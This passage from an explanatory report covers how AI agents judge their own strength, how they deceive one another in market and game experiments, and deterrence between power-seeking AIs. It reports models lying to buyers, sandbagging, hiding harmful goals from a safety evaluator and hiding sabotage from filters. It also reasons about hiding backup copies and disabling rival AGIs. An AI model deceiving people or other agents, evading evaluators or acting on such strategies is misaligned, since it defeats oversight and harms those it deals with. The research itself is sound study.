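A fake copy is a less serious problem when an agent only wants to prove its strength. If a copy in a sealed system solves hard problems without outside help, its owner must have access to a model that can solve them, even if it normally uses a different one. The rival still has to judge whether the owner can afford to use that model in the dispute. A fake copy is much more useful for hiding strength, because a strong agent can hand over a weaker model and claim that it has nothing better. A fake can also misrepresent intentions, since an aggressive agent can hand over a peaceful model as its copy.

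### When the power to disclose does harm

The ability to prove strength can leave an agent worse off on average. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an attacker faces a defender that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An AI that wants to help the defender knows whether the defender is strong or weak and can prove it publicly. The table gives both sides' payoffs for each choice the attacker can make.

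| Attacker's choice | Strong defender gets | Weak defender gets | Attacker gets if defender is strong | Attacker gets if defender is weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major attack | 0 | −10 | −2 | 3 |
| Minor attack | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| No attack | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker does best on average with a minor attack, and the defender gets a payoff of 2. With the AI, a strong defender gets 3, because the AI proves the defender's strength and the attacker stays away. But the attacker then takes silence as weakness and launches a major attack, which leaves a weak defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The same would happen if the defender could prove its own strength.

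The defender would do better if it could commit to silence before learning whether it was strong or weak, because otherwise a strong defender will always want to speak. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies senders that do not gain from revealing everything. It finds that they can do about as well without commitment as with it, but that in some equilibria they still do worse than if they had no evidence to disclose.

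An operator could try to avoid this trap by building an agent that has no way to prove its strength. The attacker would have to know this, or it would still treat the agent's silence as weakness. Silence alone would not show that the agent is unable to provide proof, because a weak agent that could disclose its strength would also stay silent.

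## How well AI agents judge their own and others' ability

An agent that overrates itself can mislead a rival without bluffing. How much others can learn from an agent's honest claims therefore depends on how well it judges its own ability.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks and solve five. Before starting, agent A gives itself a 50% chance of solving each task. Agent B gives itself a 90% chance on the five tasks it goes on to solve and 80% on the five it fails. A is well calibrated because it solves half the tasks, as it predicted. B is overconfident because it expects to solve 8.5 tasks but solves 5. However, B's estimates discriminate perfectly between the tasks it solves and the tasks it fails, while A's identical estimates do not discriminate at all.

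Researchers often measure discrimination as the chance that an agent gave a higher estimate to a task it solves than to one it fails, counting ties as half. Agent A scores 0.5, which is no better than guessing, and agent B scores a perfect 1. Overconfidence, the average prediction minus the actual success rate, is zero for A and 35 percentage points for B. A rival with a record of B's predictions could correct for the overconfidence and know which tasks B can solve, but no correction would reveal which tasks A can solve from A's predictions.

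### Predictions, contracts and long tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested Llama, GPT and Claude models on 1,140 short Python programming tasks. Each model estimated its chance of solving each task and, separately, attempted it. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning so that a model could not solve the task before making its prediction. Every model expected to solve more tasks than it did, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail. More capable Llama and GPT models were not consistently better at judging themselves. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose.

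A second experiment penalized overconfidence. A model received nine contract offers in turn, each paying $1 for working code and charging $1 for code that failed. It could decline any offer, and it received the results of its earlier submissions. The model could solve half of the tasks, so accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average. A model that predicted perfectly which tasks it could solve would average $4.50 over the nine contracts.

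By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost nothing. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also increased their profits, mainly by declining more contracts, since they became only slightly better at telling which ones they would succeed on. Even after repeated failures, every model still expected to succeed on more than half of the contracts.

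The models' choices were roughly rational given these mistaken estimates. Each model accepted contracts fairly consistently when its estimated chance of success was above some threshold, and these thresholds were consistent with risk-averse profit-seeking. Suppose a contract pays $1 for success and loses $1 for failure. A model that estimates its chance of success at 70% when it is really 40% would calculate an average gain of $0.40 (0.7 − 0.3) from accepting, but would actually lose $0.20 on average (0.4 − 0.6). Better decision-making would not help such a model unless its estimates also improved.

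The third experiment used 499 software repairs from a standard benchmark and allowed up to 70 tool calls (actions such as running a command) for each. Ten OpenAI and Claude models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, updated their estimates after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they later completed and, more slowly, on tasks they later failed. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

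Poor self-knowledge also makes it harder to sandbag precisely. An agent that wants to score 50 out of 100 and believes it can solve 90 of the questions might deliberately fail 40 of those. If it can really solve only 60 of the 90, it will score about 33. Barkan and colleagues expected the models of late 2025 to miss their target scores by enough for observers to notice, scoring too low.

### When strong and weak models make the same claim

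Two studies cover newer models. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks. A separate agent built on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked one large and two small models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting.

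| Model | Study | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Kaddour and colleagues | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Kaddour and colleagues | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kaddour and colleagues | 61% | 27% |
| GLM-5.2 | Suvarna and colleagues | about 86% | 73% |
| Tmax-9B | Suvarna and colleagues | about 77% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Suvarna and colleagues | about 80% | 42% |

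The table does not show that GLM-5.2 judges its own ability better than Claude Opus 4.5 does, because the two studies used different tasks and a model that rarely succeeds has more room to overestimate itself.

In Suvarna and colleagues' study, GLM-5.2's success rate was 31 percentage points higher than Qwen3.5-9B's, but the rate it predicted for itself was only about 6 points higher. On one task from a harder set, both models predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. This resembles a pooling equilibrium, except that neither model is being dishonest. Penalties for false claims would not immediately separate the two models, because the weaker one overestimates its own ability. It would first have to learn from its losses, as Claude Sonnet 3.5 did with the contracts.

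Seeing more of the work did not reliably improve the estimates. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, agents that saw only the task and the original code had discrimination scores of 0.53 to 0.64, compared with 0.51 to 0.58 for agents that saw the finished work, although these differences could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at the three-quarter point, which was below its actual success rate. The estimate fell at least as much on tasks it completed successfully as on those it failed, so the decline did little to show which tasks would fail.

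Telling reviewers to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the instruction lowered estimates about equally for good and bad work, so anyone who knew how much the model usually overestimates could have made the same correction without the instruction.

According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), smaller models are generally overconfident on all kinds of tasks, and larger ones are overconfident on difficult tasks. None of these studies covers the strongest proprietary models of late 2026, which may judge their own ability better. But although any given task is easier for a stronger model, beating an equally strong rival is just as hard.

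### Training agents to predict failure

Developers can train agents to make better predictions. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small and fairly old model, in text-based games and a simulated online shop. The main reward at each step was

1 − (c − Y)²

where c is the agent's stated confidence and Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. With a true chance of 30%, the agent earns 0.79 on average by saying 30% and 0.43 by saying 90%, so it does best to report the true figure.

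Training on recorded attempts raised the discrimination score from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85 across the three environments. Part of this gain came from tracking how far an attempt had gone. In two environments, a formula using only the step number and output length discriminated better than the trained model.

Hathidara also trained the model on live attempts at household tasks in one of the text games. The model's calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and success rate, fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, largely because it learned that it usually failed. It also got better at recognising from the first step which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a good attempt at a task from a bad one. An arbitration agent with the same abilities would know which disputes to avoid, but not whether a hearing was going well. Paying for this training would be in its operator's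 own interest, because an overconfident agent takes losing cases to arbitration.

### Judging others from their record or their work

Models are often good at judging others when they can see a track record. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) showed a model five earlier questions with four peers' answers and asked it to name the most trustworthy peer. One peer had always been right and the other three always wrong, but the model wasn't told which answers were correct.

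On a broad knowledge test, most models picked the reliable peer more than 90% of the time. On a harder science test, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 85% and 92.5%. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, scored between 40% and 52.5% even after training for this task, compared with 25% for guessing. The science test had only 40 questions, but a guesser would score 40% or more about 3% of the time.

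The small models probably struggled because a judge needs to know some of the answers to tell who gets them right. If so, weak agents will have the most trouble recognising strong ones on the difficult problems where those agents stand out most.

An agent that relies on a peer's past record can also be misled when the peer changes. When Zhou and colleagues made the reliable peer start giving wrong answers, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on the knowledge test fell from 97% to 47%. GPT-5-mini's fell only from 86% to 81%, perhaps because it checked the peer's answers more.

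An agent's ability is harder to judge from its record when chance affects the results. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B play 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with scripted partners whose moves could fail through incompetence. When the model wrote down separate ratings for traits such as skill and cooperativeness after each round, its accuracy score for judging competence rose from 0.69 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect. With inconsistent partners, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.71. Separate ratings help because an observer can mistake an uncooperative partner for an incompetent one. In a second game, Stag Hunt, the model judged competence well even without separate ratings.

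An agent with no record of a rival's past performance might still have samples of the rival's work. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether language models could predict how other models would do on hard problems by comparing those models' correct solutions to easy ones. The predictions had about a fifth of the error of a baseline that assumed each new model was as good as the average earlier one. Hiding the reasoning behind the solutions made the error three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science. An agent that shows a rival only its finished answers therefore reveals much less about its ability.

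The method also failed when a new kind of model appeared. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the reasoning models released in early 2025, so an agent may underrate a rival that works in an unfamiliar way. The study did not test models that were hiding their strength from a rival, which an agent with something to gain might do by making its easy solutions look clumsy.

### Judging opponents and similar systems

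There is less evidence about how agents rate opponents, and much of it concerns rationality rather than strength. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) used a game in which players should guess a lower number the more rational they expect their opponents to be. Of 28 models, 21 adjusted their guesses to the type of opponent. These models guessed about 16 points lower on average against other AI models than against humans, but only about 1 point lower still against AI models like themselves. They therefore treated other AI models as almost as rational as themselves.

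Models can overrate weak opponents too. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) found that GPT-5 struggled to predict how people would expect games between imperfect players to turn out.

Some models favour their own work, but others do not. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own work 23 points higher than other models' work, while Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT-5.2-Codex's work 19 points higher than its own. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded more often, which may partly explain both results.

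A model's preference for itself may also depend on what it has been told it is. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models favoured whichever identity researchers assigned to them, even a false one. An operator could change which rivals its agent favours by changing a name in its instructions. Agents in mixed groups also cooperated less well when they could see each other's model family, according to *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026).

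### When two honest agents cannot settle

*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) provides the most direct evidence about contests. Ten models, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, held 60 three-round debates and privately estimated their chance of winning after each speech. Their average estimate rose from 73% to 83%. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended by giving themselves at least a 75% chance. The two sides' chances should add up to 100%, so at least one side in each of those debates was overconfident, even though AI judges often disagreed about who had won.

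If A and B each put their own chance of winning at 0.73, B puts A's chance at 0.27, so their estimates of A's chance differ by 0.46. No deal is acceptable to both if this gap exceeds their combined costs of fighting. If each side overrates its own chance by e, the gap is 2e, so they cannot settle once e exceeds the average of their two costs. At a cost of 0.1 each, overconfidence of just over 10 percentage points on each side is enough to prevent a deal.

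| Debaters | Average confidence | Gap | Deal possible if each side's cost is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, opening | 73% | 0.46 | No |
| Different models, closing | 83% | 0.67 | No |
| Identical copies, opening | 64% | 0.28 | No |
| Identical copies, closing | 75% | 0.50 | No |
| Copies told the odds are even, opening | 50% | 0 | Yes |
| Copies told the odds are even, closing | 57% | 0.14 | Yes |

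The results for identical copies suggest that similar agents may not agree about their odds of winning. Each copy knew its opponent was equally capable, but still thought the side it was arguing was more likely to win.

In another version, copies could see each other's stated odds of winning, but their average confidence still rose from 64% to 74%. Rational players in Fey and Ramsay's dice game would have taken an opponent's confidence as a sign that their own chances were worse. Some of the models may have inflated their public figures for effect, but these were close to their private ones.

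The models in these debates were never offered a settlement, so the debates do not prove that they would have refused one. Barkan and colleagues' contracts suggest that models act on their estimates but are also risk-averse. Risk aversion makes fighting less attractive, and so makes a deal easier to reach.

Overconfidence about tasks does not necessarily cause conflict either. An agent that can solve only 50% of problems might expect to solve 80%, but if it overrates an equal rival by the same amount, it will still expect an even contest. The reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues' study overrated other models' work as well as their own. Overconfidence prevents a deal when each agent overrates itself relative to its rival, which the debates measured and the coding studies did not.

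Unlike the models that picked a reliable peer, the debaters had no record of their opponent and had a side to defend. If the missing record caused their overconfidence, sharing the results of mock hearings should help. If having a side caused it, an operator could ask a separate copy of the model, with no side in the dispute, to estimate the odds. Prasad and Nguyen found a simpler partial remedy, which was to tell debaters to consider how the opponent could win. Confidence then rose by only 3 points during the debate instead of 10 or 11, although it still started at 67%.

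## How AI agents misrepresent themselves to other agents

An agent that bets heavily on a weak hand may be bluffing, or it may think the hand is strong. To tell deception from error, an experimenter has to know what the agent knew. Most experiments on deception between AI agents therefore give one agent a private fact, such as a card, a diagnosis or a product's features, and compare that fact with what the agent tells the others.

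### Bluffing in poker

Poker players hold private cards, so a player can bluff by making a large bet on a weak hand. A player that never bluffs wins little with its strong hands, because an observant opponent will fold whenever that player bets.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes preliminary tests of language models in Liar's Poker, a game in which each player sees only its own digits and bids on how often a digit appears in all the hands combined. OpenAI models calculated the probabilities, bid accordingly and generally assumed that nobody was bluffing, so their bids revealed their hands. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports on a five-day Texas hold 'em tournament between nine models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which most played well but struggled with bluffing.

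Software can learn to bluff without any knowledge of language. *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (2025) describes two programs that trained against each other at a simplified form of poker. One learned by trial and error, the other used an algorithm from game theory, and both ended up bluffing.

Later work tries to separate deliberate bluffs from mistakes. *Poker Arena* (2026) ran seven frontier models through 50 sessions of 1,000 hands. It treats a hand as weak if its chance of winning is below 35%, and a second model reads the player's reasoning to judge whether the player knew its hand was weak when it bet. *Readable Minds* (2026) distinguishes simple bluffs from those an agent makes because it expects a particular opponent to fold. In that study, agents with lasting memory changed their play about twice as much during a game as agents without it, and their notes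 on opponents reflected real differences in how the opponents played.

Poker is imperfect evidence about bluffing elsewhere because chance determines the strength of a hand and every player expects some bluffs. A model that bluffs about its cards might still describe its own abilities honestly.

In poker, sandbagging means playing a strong hand as if it were weak, and *Poker Arena*'s bluffing score does not count this. None of the market experiments described below gave an agent a reason to look weak to a rival. Models can underperform on purpose in tests run by people, but those tests don't measure how often they would do so to mislead another agent.

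### Hidden skill in a labour market

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) simulated a labour market in which no one, including the agent itself, could see an agent's skill directly. Clients saw a public rating that gave more weight to recent work. In each of 100 rounds, an agent either bid for jobs or trained to improve its skill. Eight language models competed against two simple fixed strategies.

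The agents could not make claims about their skill, so the simulation does not show whether they would have lied. It does show how a weaker agent can compete without lying. Apart from a random element, the platform scored each bid as

rating^0.6 × (client's budget ÷ price)^0.4

An agent with 2.5 stars that charged half the budget scored about the same as one with 4 stars that charged all of it. GPT-OSS-120B won the largest share of the market, 15%, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the budget. One of the fixed strategies had almost the same rating, but it bid 80% of the budget and won only 5% of the market.

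Agents also gained by judging their own strength well. GPT-5 agents that Chiu and colleagues prompted to assess themselves, study their rivals and plan ahead won 14.3% of the market, compared with 9.7% for agents with a standard reasoning prompt. The self-assessment instructions were to look for gaps between an agent's rating and its real competitiveness. For example, an agent with a good rating that kept losing at ordinary prices might conclude that the rating overstated its strength.

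Ratings gave agents only a limited reason to do good work, because under a flat fee, poor work damaged an agent's rating but not its immediate pay. Agents had ratings under both flat-fee and quality-linked contracts, yet linking pay to quality raised the average benefit to clients from 0.31 to 0.66 on the simulation's scale, across several versions of the market.

### Sellers who know what the buyer needs

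*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents had more room to cheat. GPT-5.1 played both buyers and sellers in a market where the seller diagnoses the buyer's problem, as with car repairs. Each buyer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem and did not know which. The seller could provide a major treatment, which cost it 6 and fixed either problem, or a minor one, which cost it 2 and fixed only small problems. A seller could therefore under-treat a big problem, or overcharge by providing the minor treatment and billing for the major one.

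Four sellers and four buyers traded for 16 rounds. Buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before in some markets but not in others. The researchers also varied the sellers' objective. The table compares the results with those of an earlier experiment on people.

| Sellers | Under-treatment, not recognisable | Under-treatment, recognisable | Overcharging, not recognisable | Overcharging, recognisable |
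|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 99.8% | 86.7% | 61.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% | 99.4% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.1, told to care only about fairness | 1.7% | 4.6% | 3.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.1, told to maximise the joint payoff | 6.4% | 3.4% | 7.1% | 7.0% |
| People | 73% | 64% | 79% | 62% |

Reputation made people somewhat more honest on both measures, but its effect on GPT-5.1 was mixed. Sellers with no stated objective under-treated less when buyers could recognise them. It is unclear whether they also overcharged less, because the table shows a large increase in overcharging, but a separate analysis of all the sellers' intended choices found a decrease of about 2 percentage points. Sellers with a fairness objective overcharged more when buyers could recognise them.

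Buyers gave sellers little financial reason to be honest. They chose mainly on price, and competition among self-interested sellers pushed the price of the major treatment down to about 4 to 6, although it cost 6 to provide. A seller that treated a big problem properly would usually have lost money. Buyers could have worked out that they were unlikely to receive the major treatment, but they kept coming back. Over the 16 rounds, the four buyers earned a total of 55 when they could recognise these sellers and 160 when they could not. They would have earned 102 by staying out of the market.

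In this experiment, each buyer knew only its own history with a seller. A shared record would have exposed cheating sooner, but it would have helped only if buyers considered honesty as well as price.

### When a penalty changes behaviour

In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a platform that pools complaints from many buyers. AI merchants wrote listings for products from the real catalogues of 3,350 brands, so the researchers could check every claim. Each merchant saw only some of a product's true features, along with its rivals' listings. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the features that the merchants added were false, depending on the model, even though they were instructed to be honest. The researchers tried six wordings of that instruction, and none solved the problem.

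The false claims also worked on AI buyers, which chose a listing with invented features over an honest one for the same product at least 80% of the time.

The platform could not check claims and saw only complaints, some of them mistaken. It lowered a merchant's rating by

c × (1 + 3.6 × r) × (D − 0.075)

whenever the complaint rate D was above 0.075. Here r is the merchant's current rating on a scale from 0 to 1, and c sets the overall severity. An honest merchant that drew mistaken complaints from 5% of its buyers lost nothing. At a complaint rate of 17.5%, a merchant with a top rating lost 0.46c and one with a middling rating lost 0.28c. The penalty rises with the rating because Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so each false claim by such a seller produces fewer complaints.

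This protected buyers by reducing dishonest merchants' sales, but on its own it barely changed what the merchants wrote. They became more honest only when the system added a note after their rating fell. The note told them to watch their rating and sales and to reconsider anything that might have lowered them, without mentioning honesty or false claims. A generic note added at the same moments had almost no effect.

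When merchants kept the lesson in memory, the share of false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two open-weight models, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, and by 17 and 34 points in GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without the memory, merchants resumed lying as their ratings recovered. Explaining in the prompt that false claims would reduce ratings and sales was much less effective. Merchants often mentioned these consequences in their reasoning, but about half of the claims they added were still false.

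These results qualify the theory of costly lies, in which an agent stops bluffing once the expected loss exceeds the gain. The merchants were already losing sales, but did not change until something prompted them to look for the cause. An operator who reads the sales figures could tell its agent to look. The operator could also tell the agent to lie more carefully, though the models were bad at this. When Yang and colleagues told merchants to keep complaints just below the level that triggered a penalty, 47% to 77% of the claims they added were false, far too many to avoid the penalty.

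### Announcements that agents do not keep

An agent can also lie about what it intends to do. These lies are weak evidence of how it would describe its strength, but they show how agents treat cheap talk. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for 10 rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced a move and then chose its actual move. The agents then saw what the others had done and recorded how much they trusted them.

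| Model | Lowest share of broken announcements | Highest share of broken announcements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3%, when the group's reward depended on its lowest effort | 96.7%, when splitting a restaurant bill |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2%, when fishing from a shared lake | 98.6%, when choosing whether to visit a bar that might be crowded |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0%, when the group's reward depended on its lowest effort | 61.9%, when one agent had to pay or all would lose |

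These figures are for groups that all ran the same model. In the games with the most broken announcements, the agent's private plan usually already described the mismatch between its announcement and its action. A written plan may not reflect how a model reaches its decision, but it suggests that most of these agents had not simply changed their minds.

In the restaurant game, an expensive meal is worth 5 more to the agent that orders it and adds 6 to a bill that all five agents split equally. The agent pays only 1.2 of that, so it gains 3.8, although everyone does better if all five order cheap meals. GPT-5.2 agents kept announcing cheap meals and ordering expensive ones in all 10 rounds. Llama agents broke their announcements just as often, but they announced expensive meals and ordered cheap ones, which left the whole group better off.

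A public record made some agents more honest without making them more cooperative. When one Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents, about 90% of announcements were false in the first round, and none were false by the fourth. Every agent still ordered the expensive meal, but now announced that it would. This may be because the agents had no reason to promise to order a cheap meal once nobody believed the promise.

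Agents that took other agents' announcements at face value did badly, as did the models that believed every bid in Liar's Poker. A single Llama agent earned an average of 0.02 per round in a group with four Claude agents, which earned 2.62 each. Llama tended to order a cheap meal when the Claude agents said they would, but they then ordered expensive ones. It did slightly worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else's promises.

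### Hiding a motive or a private signal

*Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (Pham, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 in two games. In the first, one model played a tourist who wanted authentic local food, and another played a consultant advising the tourist. The consultant knew that one of two restaurants was authentic and that the other would pay the consultant a 20% commission.

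The consultant was supposed to balance its business needs against its reputation, and it had no instruction to deceive. When the tourist fully trusted it and both remembered earlier consultations, three of the four models recommended the sponsor in most trials, and Claude did so in 85%. When the tourist was less trusting, GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama recommended the sponsor in at most half of trials. When these three did recommend it, the tourist followed their advice at least 95% of the time.

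In the second game, a model with harmful goals faced a safety evaluation by another model. Confessing would earn it 5 points if the evaluator approved it and nothing otherwise. Hiding its goals would earn it 15 points if it was approved and lose it 10 if it was caught. All four models chose deception every time, even when the instructions left the choice to them.

This 100% figure is weak evidence that models are inclined to deceive. If an honest model could count on approval, deception would still pay whenever its chance of success exceeded 60%, because

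15 × 0.6 − 10 × 0.4 = 5

Three of the four models always succeeded. The instructions described the model as a skilled liar that put its own deployment above human welfare. They also said not to reveal whether it was confessing or deceiving until the evaluator had decided, which left little room for an open confession.

In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) studied what agents reveal when they trade. Three agents each received private information about a yes-or-no question and bet on the answer in a prediction market. In some markets, they could post public comments, and they could also leave private notes for themselves. In 99% of markets, the public comments were shorter on average than the private notes and differed in content.

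Galanis calls this hoarding information, although a short comment is not necessarily deceptive. For a separate measure, another model judged how much each comment revealed about the trader's private information. Agents revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in markets that they knew would last nine rounds. They seemed to behave as if the market were about to close, and then became secretive again. Agents that plan this poorly would find it hard to sandbag in a small dispute to gain an advantage in a later, larger one.

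Talk can help agents act more consistently, even though allowing comments did not make market prices more accurate. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had four small open-weight models play repeated two-player games, with or without a short message before each move. Agents switched moves between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages, with some alternating almost mechanically, and 18.9% of the time with messages. Average payoffs were also higher with messages. Messages made agents steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and less steady in five.

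The experiment measured how steady the predicted moves were, not whether the messages were honest. In one model, Qwen 2.5, even irrelevant text made predicted moves steadier, though less so than a real message from the partner. A rival's message could therefore make an agent easier to predict even if the agent learned nothing true from it.

### Being able to deceive and being inclined to

Experiments that tell an agent to deceive mainly show what it can do. When Pham told models to deceive, most succeeded nearly every time. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a longer, more open-ended game in which agents did less well. Twelve agents built a computer game together, and each day a die roll secretly made some of them saboteurs, who had to slip references to eggs into the computer game. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this undetected, each on its second attempt.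 Opus hid an egg as a visual shape, which the other agents' text filters could not catch.

The other agents also sometimes mistook clumsy work for sabotage. They voted out GPT-5, which was never a saboteur, after DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to see an egg in the blank spaces of GPT-5's code. An agent that deliberately did poor work to seem weak might therefore attract suspicion instead.

An agent's inclination to deceive is harder to measure, because it depends heavily on the goals in its instructions. In Erlei and Meub's market, a one-sentence objective cut the rate of under-treatment from 100% to below 7%. GPT-5.1 cheated without being told to maximise its own payoff, but it was still instructed to find a strategy for the game. Shi and colleagues told their agents to maximise their outcome. Yang and colleagues' merchants are better evidence of such an inclination, since they lied despite instructions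 to be honest, although they were also under pressure to win sales.

This objection matters less for predicting how agents will behave in commercial use, because firms will often tell their agents to win. In the data-centre dispute, an agent told to get as much computing time as possible would be in much the same position as a self-interested seller. The experiments suggest that many models in that position would mislead a rival if they benefited from it, but they don't show how often models would lie about their own strength in particular.

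These experiments used points or simulated money as stakes, and the newest models named in them, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, date from early 2026. More capable models may lie more skilfully, but they may also be better at recognising which lie caused a penalty. In Yang and colleagues' study, a warning describing the reputation penalty reduced false claims to less than half in GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but left them above 70% in the two open-weight models.

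Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Many of these agents had instructions that described the situation as a game, which could have encouraged lying, since bluffing in a game harms nobody. In a more realistic test, a model that suspected researchers were watching might be more honest than in a real dispute. The measured rates could therefore be too high or too low, and comparing the same agents in games and in real transactions would help to show which.

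## Whether deterrence between AI agents would be stable

An agent deters a rival when the rival could attack but expects to do better by not attacking. In the data-centre dispute, both firms will survive whatever the arbitrator decides. Other AI agents may be able to do each other more lasting harm, for example by breaking into a rival's systems and deleting the rival. Whether they hold back depends partly on how likely each one thinks it is to succeed.

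Suppose victory is worth 1 to an attacker, the status quo is worth 0.5, and a failed attack is worth −0.5 because the target retaliates. If the attacker puts its chance of success at p, attacking is worth, on average,

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−0.5) = 1.5p − 0.5

This is more than 0.5 only when p is above 2/3, so a rival that rates its chances lower than that will hold back. In general, the threshold is

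(status quo − failed attack) ÷ (victory − failed attack)

| Change to the example | Chance of success above which a rival attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| A failed attack is worth −2 because retaliation is harsher | 83% |
| The status quo is worth 0.7 because the two agents trade | 80% |
| The status quo is worth 0.2 because the rival expects to decline | 47% |

Deterrence can fail even when neither side's strength has changed, because a rival that expects little from peace may attack despite being more likely to lose than win.

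The threshold also has to leave room for error. Suppose a rival's true chance of success is 60% and its estimates of that chance have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. About a quarter of its estimates will be high enough to make attacking look worthwhile. If it makes ten estimates with independent errors, there is a 95% chance that at least one will be that high. With the harsher retaliation in the table, these figures fall to 1% and 9%. Estimates by the same model would probably share many errors, so repeating them would add less risk than these figures imply.

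Overconfidence raises each agent's estimate of its chance of winning. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters were, on average, 73% confident of winning at the start. An agent that confident of defeating an equal rival would already be above the 67% threshold.

### Bluffs, hidden strength and backup copies

A bluff can deter an attack for a while. Suppose a rival has an 80% chance of defeating a weak agent, which makes attacking worth 0.7 to the rival. That is more than peace is worth to it, so it attacks. If the weak agent persuades the rival that the chance is only 60%, attacking seems to be worth 0.4, which is less than peace, and the rival does not attack. Once the rival discovers the bluff, perhaps by demanding a test that the weak agent cannot pass, its estimate returns to 80% and deterrence fails.

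Widespread bluffing can also leave strong agents exposed. Suppose a rival attacks only if it expects to win more than 65% of the time. It would defeat strong agents 50% of the time and bluffers 80% of the time, but it can't tell them apart. If half of all displays of strength are bluffs, the rival expects to win 65% of the time and holds back. If 60% are bluffs, it expects to win 68% of the time and attacks both strong agents and bluffers.

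Sandbagging can undo deterrence between equals. Suppose an agent hides enough of its strength to raise its rival's estimate of the chance that an attack would succeed from 50% to 70%. The rival now values an attack at 0.55, more than the 0.5 it gets from peace, so it attacks. The true chance of success is still 50%, so the attack is really worth only 0.25. The agent that hid its strength could have avoided the attack by revealing it. Hiding strength makes sense only if surprise, or another advantage of looking weak, is worth the extra risk of being attacked.

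An agent may want to reveal only some information about its backup copies. Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of destroying any one copy, and the attack fails if any copy survives. If the agent has two copies and the attacker's chances against each are independent, the attack succeeds 64% of the time, just too rarely to be worthwhile. But an attacker that knows of only one copy will still attack, so the agent does best to prove that the second copy exists while hiding where it is.

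### A race between attack and defence

In some conflicts, being ready first may matter more than being stronger. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model such a conflict to ask whether the future will contain one superintelligent AI or several. In their model, artificial general intelligences (AGIs) seek power and can plan strategically. The first AGI to arrive has a reason to disable the others before they can interfere with its goals, and a later one has a reason to build a defence before that happens.

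The simplest version has two agents and three durations that matter. The lag is how far the second agent's development trails the first's. The attack time is how long the first agent needs to plan and carry out an attack, and the defence time is how long the second needs to protect itself. The attack succeeds if

attack time < lag + defence time

| Attack time | Lag | Defence time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
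| 10 days | 6 days | 5 days | The attack succeeds, because the defence is ready on day 11 |
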